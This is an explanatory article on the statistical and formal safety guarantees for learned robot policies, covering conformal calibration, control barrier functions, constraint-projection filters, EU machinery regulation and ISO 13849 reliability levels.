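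### How often BOKBO's bound held

Singh and colleagues tested three targets in simulation. They repeatedly split their data at random into training, calibration and test sets, and checked whether the share of executed test chunks that were unsafe stayed within the target. The table gives their results for ten pick-and-place tasks with the policy OpenVLA-OFT. When the robot never abstained, 8.6% of chunks were unsafe and it completed 68% of tasks.

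| Target ε | Splits in which the bound held | Median unsafe share | Decisions on which the robot abstained | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | – | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 86% | 2.7% | 22% | 70% |
| 10% | 87% | 6.1% | 3% | 70% |

At the 1% target, the robot never acted, because with 75 calibration decisions 1/(n + 1) is already 1.3% and no threshold can meet the target. The 10% target is easy to meet, because the policy was already below 10% without a gate.

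The 5% bound failed in 14% of splits, which doesn't by itself contradict the theory. Conformal risk control limits the error averaged over many possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too permissive. The test sets were also small, with about 75 decisions each. The robot executed around 58 of these, so three unsafe chunks were enough to exceed 5%. With five times as much data, the bound held in 94% of splits.

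A simpler method, which picks a threshold on held-out data without the correction, had an average unsafe share of 3.4%, against 3.1% for BOKBO. The upper end of the range across splits was 14.3% for the simpler method and 6.1% for BOKBO. These results may be somewhat optimistic for new situations, because the larger dataset has 1,250 decisions from only 250 test cells, and random splits probably put closely related decisions in both the calibration and test sets.

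Abstaining also has no physical consequence in these tests, and the bound doesn't cover what happens after the robot abstains. Singh and colleagues mention a fallback policy only as part of a planned real-robot version.

### Average and conditional guarantees

"At most 5% unsafe" can refer to all decisions or only to those the robot executes. The calibration procedure limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. Singh and colleagues state in their theorem that the same limit applies to the share of executed decisions that are unsafe, but this doesn't follow from the calibration. If the robot executes 78% of decisions and 5% of all decisions are both executed and unsafe, then 6.4% of executed decisions are unsafe. If it executed only 10% of decisions, half of those could be unsafe and the calibration would still meet its 5% limit. The difference hardly affected their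 results, because the robot executed most of its decisions.

A bound that holds on average can also fail for particular tasks. In the larger test, one threshold for all ten tasks kept the unsafe share within 5% in 94% of splits overall, but in only 71% of splits for the task with a ketchup bottle. Singh and colleagues therefore calibrated a separate threshold for each task, a method called Mondrian calibration. This kept the unsafe share within 5% in at least 93% of splits for every task, but the share of decisions executed fell from 80% to 74%.

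Separate thresholds need more data, because at the 5% level every task needs at least 19 calibration decisions. With the 38 or so available per task, the rule allows no unsafe chunk to pass during calibration. The method also works only for groups that developers define in advance, so it can give a bound for "moving pans" or "handing over spoons", but not for the particular scene in front of the robot.

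The bound held less often when conditions changed. The system creates its candidates by adding random noise to one chunk, and Singh and colleagues calibrated it for noise levels up to 0.20. At 0.25, the median unsafe share rose to 8.7% and the bound held in 34% of splits. The bound held in 42% of splits when they applied the head to another policy, π0-FAST, without retraining the head, and also in 42% for the ketchup task when the head had not trained on that task.

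Finally, the guarantee covers only what the labels count as unsafe. Almost all violations in this study were contact forces above a limit. With a limit of 50 newtons for every object, 45% of chunks were unsafe, and even expert demonstrations with a pack of butter exceeded the limit 92% of the time. The researchers therefore set each task's limit from its demonstrations, which put the limit for butter at 260 newtons. A 250-newton push on the butter counts as safe under this limit, although it would break the 200-newton rule that Fan and colleagues used.

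### From an uncertainty head to task failure

A theorem can also link a head's errors to the robot's chance of failing its task. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a system called R2-VLA. Its policy receives a few relevant demonstrations as extra input, and a head estimates how far the proposed action chunk is from what an expert would do. If the estimate exceeds a threshold τ, the robot executes the expert's action instead of the proposed chunk.

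Leaving out a term that is normally negligible, the theorem is

R(τ) ≤ R_E + Lc·U(τ) + N·ℓ(τ)/S(c).

R(τ) is the robot's chance of failing the task, and R_E is the expert's chance of failing it when acting alone. U(τ) is the expected sum of the head's error estimates over all steps where the robot acts on its own. N is the average number of decisions per episode, and ℓ(τ) is the head's average prediction loss. The constant L measures how strongly the next state depends on the action, and c can be any number above 1. S(c) is the loss when the head underestimates an error by a factor of c, and S(2) is about 0.24.

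The proof compares two robots that start in the same state, one running R2-VLA and the other controlled entirely by the expert. As long as they stay in the same state, they have the same outcome. They can separate only at a step where R2-VLA acts on its own. If the head's estimate is accurate to within a factor of c, the estimate limits the chance of separating. If the head badly underestimates the error, the robots may separate, but such underestimates are rare when the prediction loss is small. Adding up these chances over the episode gives the bound.

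Each premise limits what the theorem can show:

- **The expert succeeds.** The bound can never be lower than R_E, so an expert who fails 10% of the time leaves at least a 10% bound. In the experiments, the expert was another trained policy.
- **Similar actions lead to similar next states.** The theorem requires the probability distributions of the next state to differ by at most L times the distance between the two actions. If the robot's motion is deterministic, two slightly different actions lead to two different states with certainty, and no finite L satisfies this.
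- **The head is accurate where the robot actually goes.** ℓ(τ) is the loss on situations that arise while R2-VLA is running, which can be higher than the loss on the training demonstrations.
- **Episodes have a finite average length.** A time limit ensures this.

The smoothness premise is the hardest to satisfy. If random disturbances spread the pan's position with a standard deviation of 1 mm, L is about 0.4 per millimetre. If the robot then makes 100 decisions with an error of 0.1 mm each, the errors add about 4 to the bound, which makes it useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The last term is also hard to keep small. With 100 decisions and c = 2, the head's average loss would have to be about 0.00012 to keep that term at 5%.

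The theorem shows what to improve: the head should not underestimate large errors, and the robot should act alone only when the estimated error is small. But it doesn't give a usable failure rate, and it concerns failed tasks rather than injuries.

### Calibrating on whole episodes

R2-VLA's numerical guarantee comes from a separate test that doesn't need the smoothness premise. For each of ten candidate thresholds, the researchers run complete calibration episodes with the expert available and count the failures. They then calculate the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit ε. A threshold passes if this probability is at most 0.05/10, or 0.5%. They choose the passing threshold with the fewest requests to the expert.

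Suppose the limit is 10% and no failures occur in 50 episodes. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of this result would be 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.515%, which is slightly too high for the threshold to pass. It would pass with 51 episodes and no failures. If the episodes are independent and come from the conditions of use, there is at least a 95% chance that the chosen threshold meets the limit. This guarantee is stronger than that of conformal risk control, which holds only on average over calibration sets. The test also covers the changes that the expert's interventions cause, because each threshold is active while the robot runs.

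R2-VLA later adds the expert's corrections to its stored demonstrations, which changes how the policy behaves. The guarantee then requires new calibration episodes, and the allowed 5% error applies to all rounds combined.

In simulation, R2-VLA met its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of policy and task set. In the twelfth, it succeeded 78.9% of the time against a target of 80%, which is within the noise of about 1,000 test runs. Several other results were only slightly above target, although the calibration test should build in a larger margin. With 200 calibration episodes and a 20% failure limit, for example, a threshold passes only if at most 25 episodes (12.5%) fail. In the final tests with that limit, 17% to 21% of runs failed. Unless there were many more than 200 calibration episodes, they may have been somewhat easier than the test episodes.

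The guarantee applies to the robot and the expert together. With π0-FAST, R2-VLA sent 49% of decisions to the expert, and average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. Sending the same share at random gave 65.5%, so most of the gain comes from how the head selects which decisions to send. But the expert would have to supply about half of the robot's actions.

### A proof about one distance

A control barrier function replaces counts of past outcomes with a rule about motion. Let d be the distance from the pan to a hand, and suppose it must never drop below 10 cm. Define the barrier function

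h = d − 10 cm,

which is positive while the pan is far enough away. The controller allows only motions for which

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. If the hand is still and the pan moves straight towards it at speed v, then ḣ = −v, and the rule becomes v ≤ αh.

With α = 2 per second, the pan may approach the hand at up to 50 cm/s when it is 35 cm away. At 20 cm the limit is 20 cm/s, and at 12 cm it is 4 cm/s. If h starts at h₀, it stays at or above h₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. So the pan never comes within 10 cm of the hand, whatever the policy proposes.

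This proof requires the controller to know d, the arm to follow the speed command, and a permitted motion to exist. If the hand moves towards the pan at 50 cm/s from 20 cm away, the rule requires the pan to retreat at 30 cm/s or more. If the arm can't do that, perhaps because a wall is behind it, the guarantee no longer holds. The controller must also update often enough. With a stationary hand and 20 updates per second, h can fall by at most half between updates if α = 10, but if α is above 20 the pan could cross the limit before the next update.

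A safety head's risk score can't simply replace h. If a network estimated the distance with an error of at most 3 cm in every situation, developers could add 3 cm to the limit and keep the proof. A high AUROC doesn't bound the worst error. Testing can at best provide a confidence bound on how often the error exceeds 3 cm, and the proof then holds only for episodes in which the error stays within 3 cm.

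### Where perception breaks the proof in AEGIS

AEGIS, the safety filter in *VLSA*, uses this kind of rule in three dimensions. A vision-language model identifies the single obstacle most likely to be in the way, and an object detector finds it in the image. Depth cameras measure points on the obstacle's surface, and the software fits an ellipsoid around those points. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. The filter uses the gap between the ellipsoids as h and picks the permitted command closest to the policy's own.

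The theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the obstacle correctly and each ellipsoid fully encloses the real object it represents. It doesn't cover the rest of the arm or any obstacle the model didn't identify.

With the filter, 77.9% of simulated episodes were free of collisions when the policy controlled only the gripper's position, and 68.9% when it also controlled the gripper's orientation. These rates are about four times those without the filter. *VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions mainly to misidentified obstacles, inaccurate locations and missing surface points, and notes that other parts of the arm can also hit things.

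The software can violate the theorem's premise when it removes stray measurements, because it discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre. On a pan, those points could include the end of the handle, so the ellipsoid might not cover it. The controller could then calculate that h was positive at every step while the gripper hit the handle, which means a log of h can't reveal this kind of error.

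Avoiding obstacles usually helped the robot finish its task, because a fallen object can block the target. With full control of the gripper, average success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, but on the longest tasks it fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. *VLSA* reports that the filter can push the arm into positions that rarely appear in the policy's training data, where the policy sometimes behaves erratically.

### ATACOM and constraints drawn by hand

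ATACOM changes the commands in a different way. Given a set of constraints, it calculates which directions of motion keep the robot within them and converts every command from the policy into those directions. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, write the resulting command as

a_safe = a_drift(s) + a_err(s) + B(s)a_policy.

B(s) reshapes the policy's command according to the robot's current state s. a_drift compensates for motion that would happen without any command, and a_err pushes the robot back if a disturbance has carried it past a limit. The layer can recalculate these terms 60 times a second, while the policy issues 15 commands a second, so the layer can respond to the arm's motion between commands.

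The proof requires a model of how commands move the robot and an exact formula for each constraint, and each formula must vary smoothly with the robot's state. Under these assumptions, a robot that starts within the constraints stays within them. If outside disturbances occur, the guarantee only bounds how far they can push the robot beyond the constraints.

Tölle and colleagues covered critical parts of a real robot arm with virtual spheres and enclosed the obstacles in virtual boxes. In three pick-and-place tasks, they report no violations with ATACOM, while the unfiltered π0 policy often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. Average task time rose from 23 to 25 seconds with ATACOM. They also tested an air hockey policy fine-tuned only on safe demonstrations, running 500 simulated episodes at each stage of fine-tuning. The policy still broke the limits on its own, but stayed within them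 when ATACOM was added.

These results show that the method can enforce constraints it has been given, but they are a weak test of perception. The software could separate objects from the background, but the researchers drew the boxes themselves to make them reliable. AEGIS found its obstacle automatically and had many more collisions. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but this difference is consistent with *VLSA*'s explanation that most failures come from perception. Tölle and colleagues say their main limitation is that the constraints must be known in advance.

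A learned head can still be useful alongside such a filter. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, risk heads rank the candidate actions, but a separate geometric check decides which ones the robot may execute. The heads can't approve an action the check has rejected, so a bad prediction can't weaken the enforced constraints. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover unmodelled loads, sensor blind spots or flexible obstacles. A pan the robot has just picked up could be an unmodelled load, and a sleeve could be a flexible obstacle.

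### Machinery law

In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will set the main legal requirements for robots sold as machines. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as the Northern Ireland Assembly notes. Machines placed on the market before then must comply with the directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour fully or partly evolves through machine learning. A gate that keeps learning in customers' kitchens would clearly fall under this rule if it performed a safety function. It is less clear whether the rule covers a head whose weights stay frozen after sale. Either way, the manufacturer has to assess the risks of the whole machine, including what happens when the head is wrong.

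The EU amended these rules in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act, so in principle manufacturers won't need a separate conformity assessment under that act, as Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. In exchange, Article 3 of the Omnibus requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation.

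Critics worry about weaker protection in the meantime. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that AI now performs functions that mechanical safeguards used to, and that its failure could kill someone. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the level of protection is supposed to stay equivalent. Until standards specific to machinery exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, and they must base their risk assessments on current technical standards.

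### Required failure rates and what testing can show

The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218 (new edition in 2025), relies on others such as ISO 13849-1 (last revised in 2023) to specify how reliable a safety function must be. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for the safety functions of industrial robots, means a rate between one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours. A household robot would come under other standards, but these figures give an idea of the reliability that safety engineers expect.

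The failure rates in ISO 13849-1 mainly describe random faults in components, such as a relay that sticks. The standard addresses software errors by setting requirements for how developers specify, write and test the code. A classifier head that labels a hand as a towel has no broken component, and its code may be correct, so neither approach fits this error well. Li and colleagues list certified robustness for robot trajectories among the open problems in VLA safety.

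Testing alone can't realistically demonstrate level d. If a system runs for T hours with no dangerous failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/T per hour. Lowering that bound to one in a million per hour takes 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years for one robot or about three and a half years for 100 robots running day and night. Any change to the head or the policy during that time would require new evidence.

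The test with 300 hazards falls far short of this. If one hazard occurs per hour, a miss rate of up to 1% could mean one missed hazard every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for level d. Even if a hazard occurred only once a year, the bound would be about 1.1 misses per million hours, still slightly above the limit.
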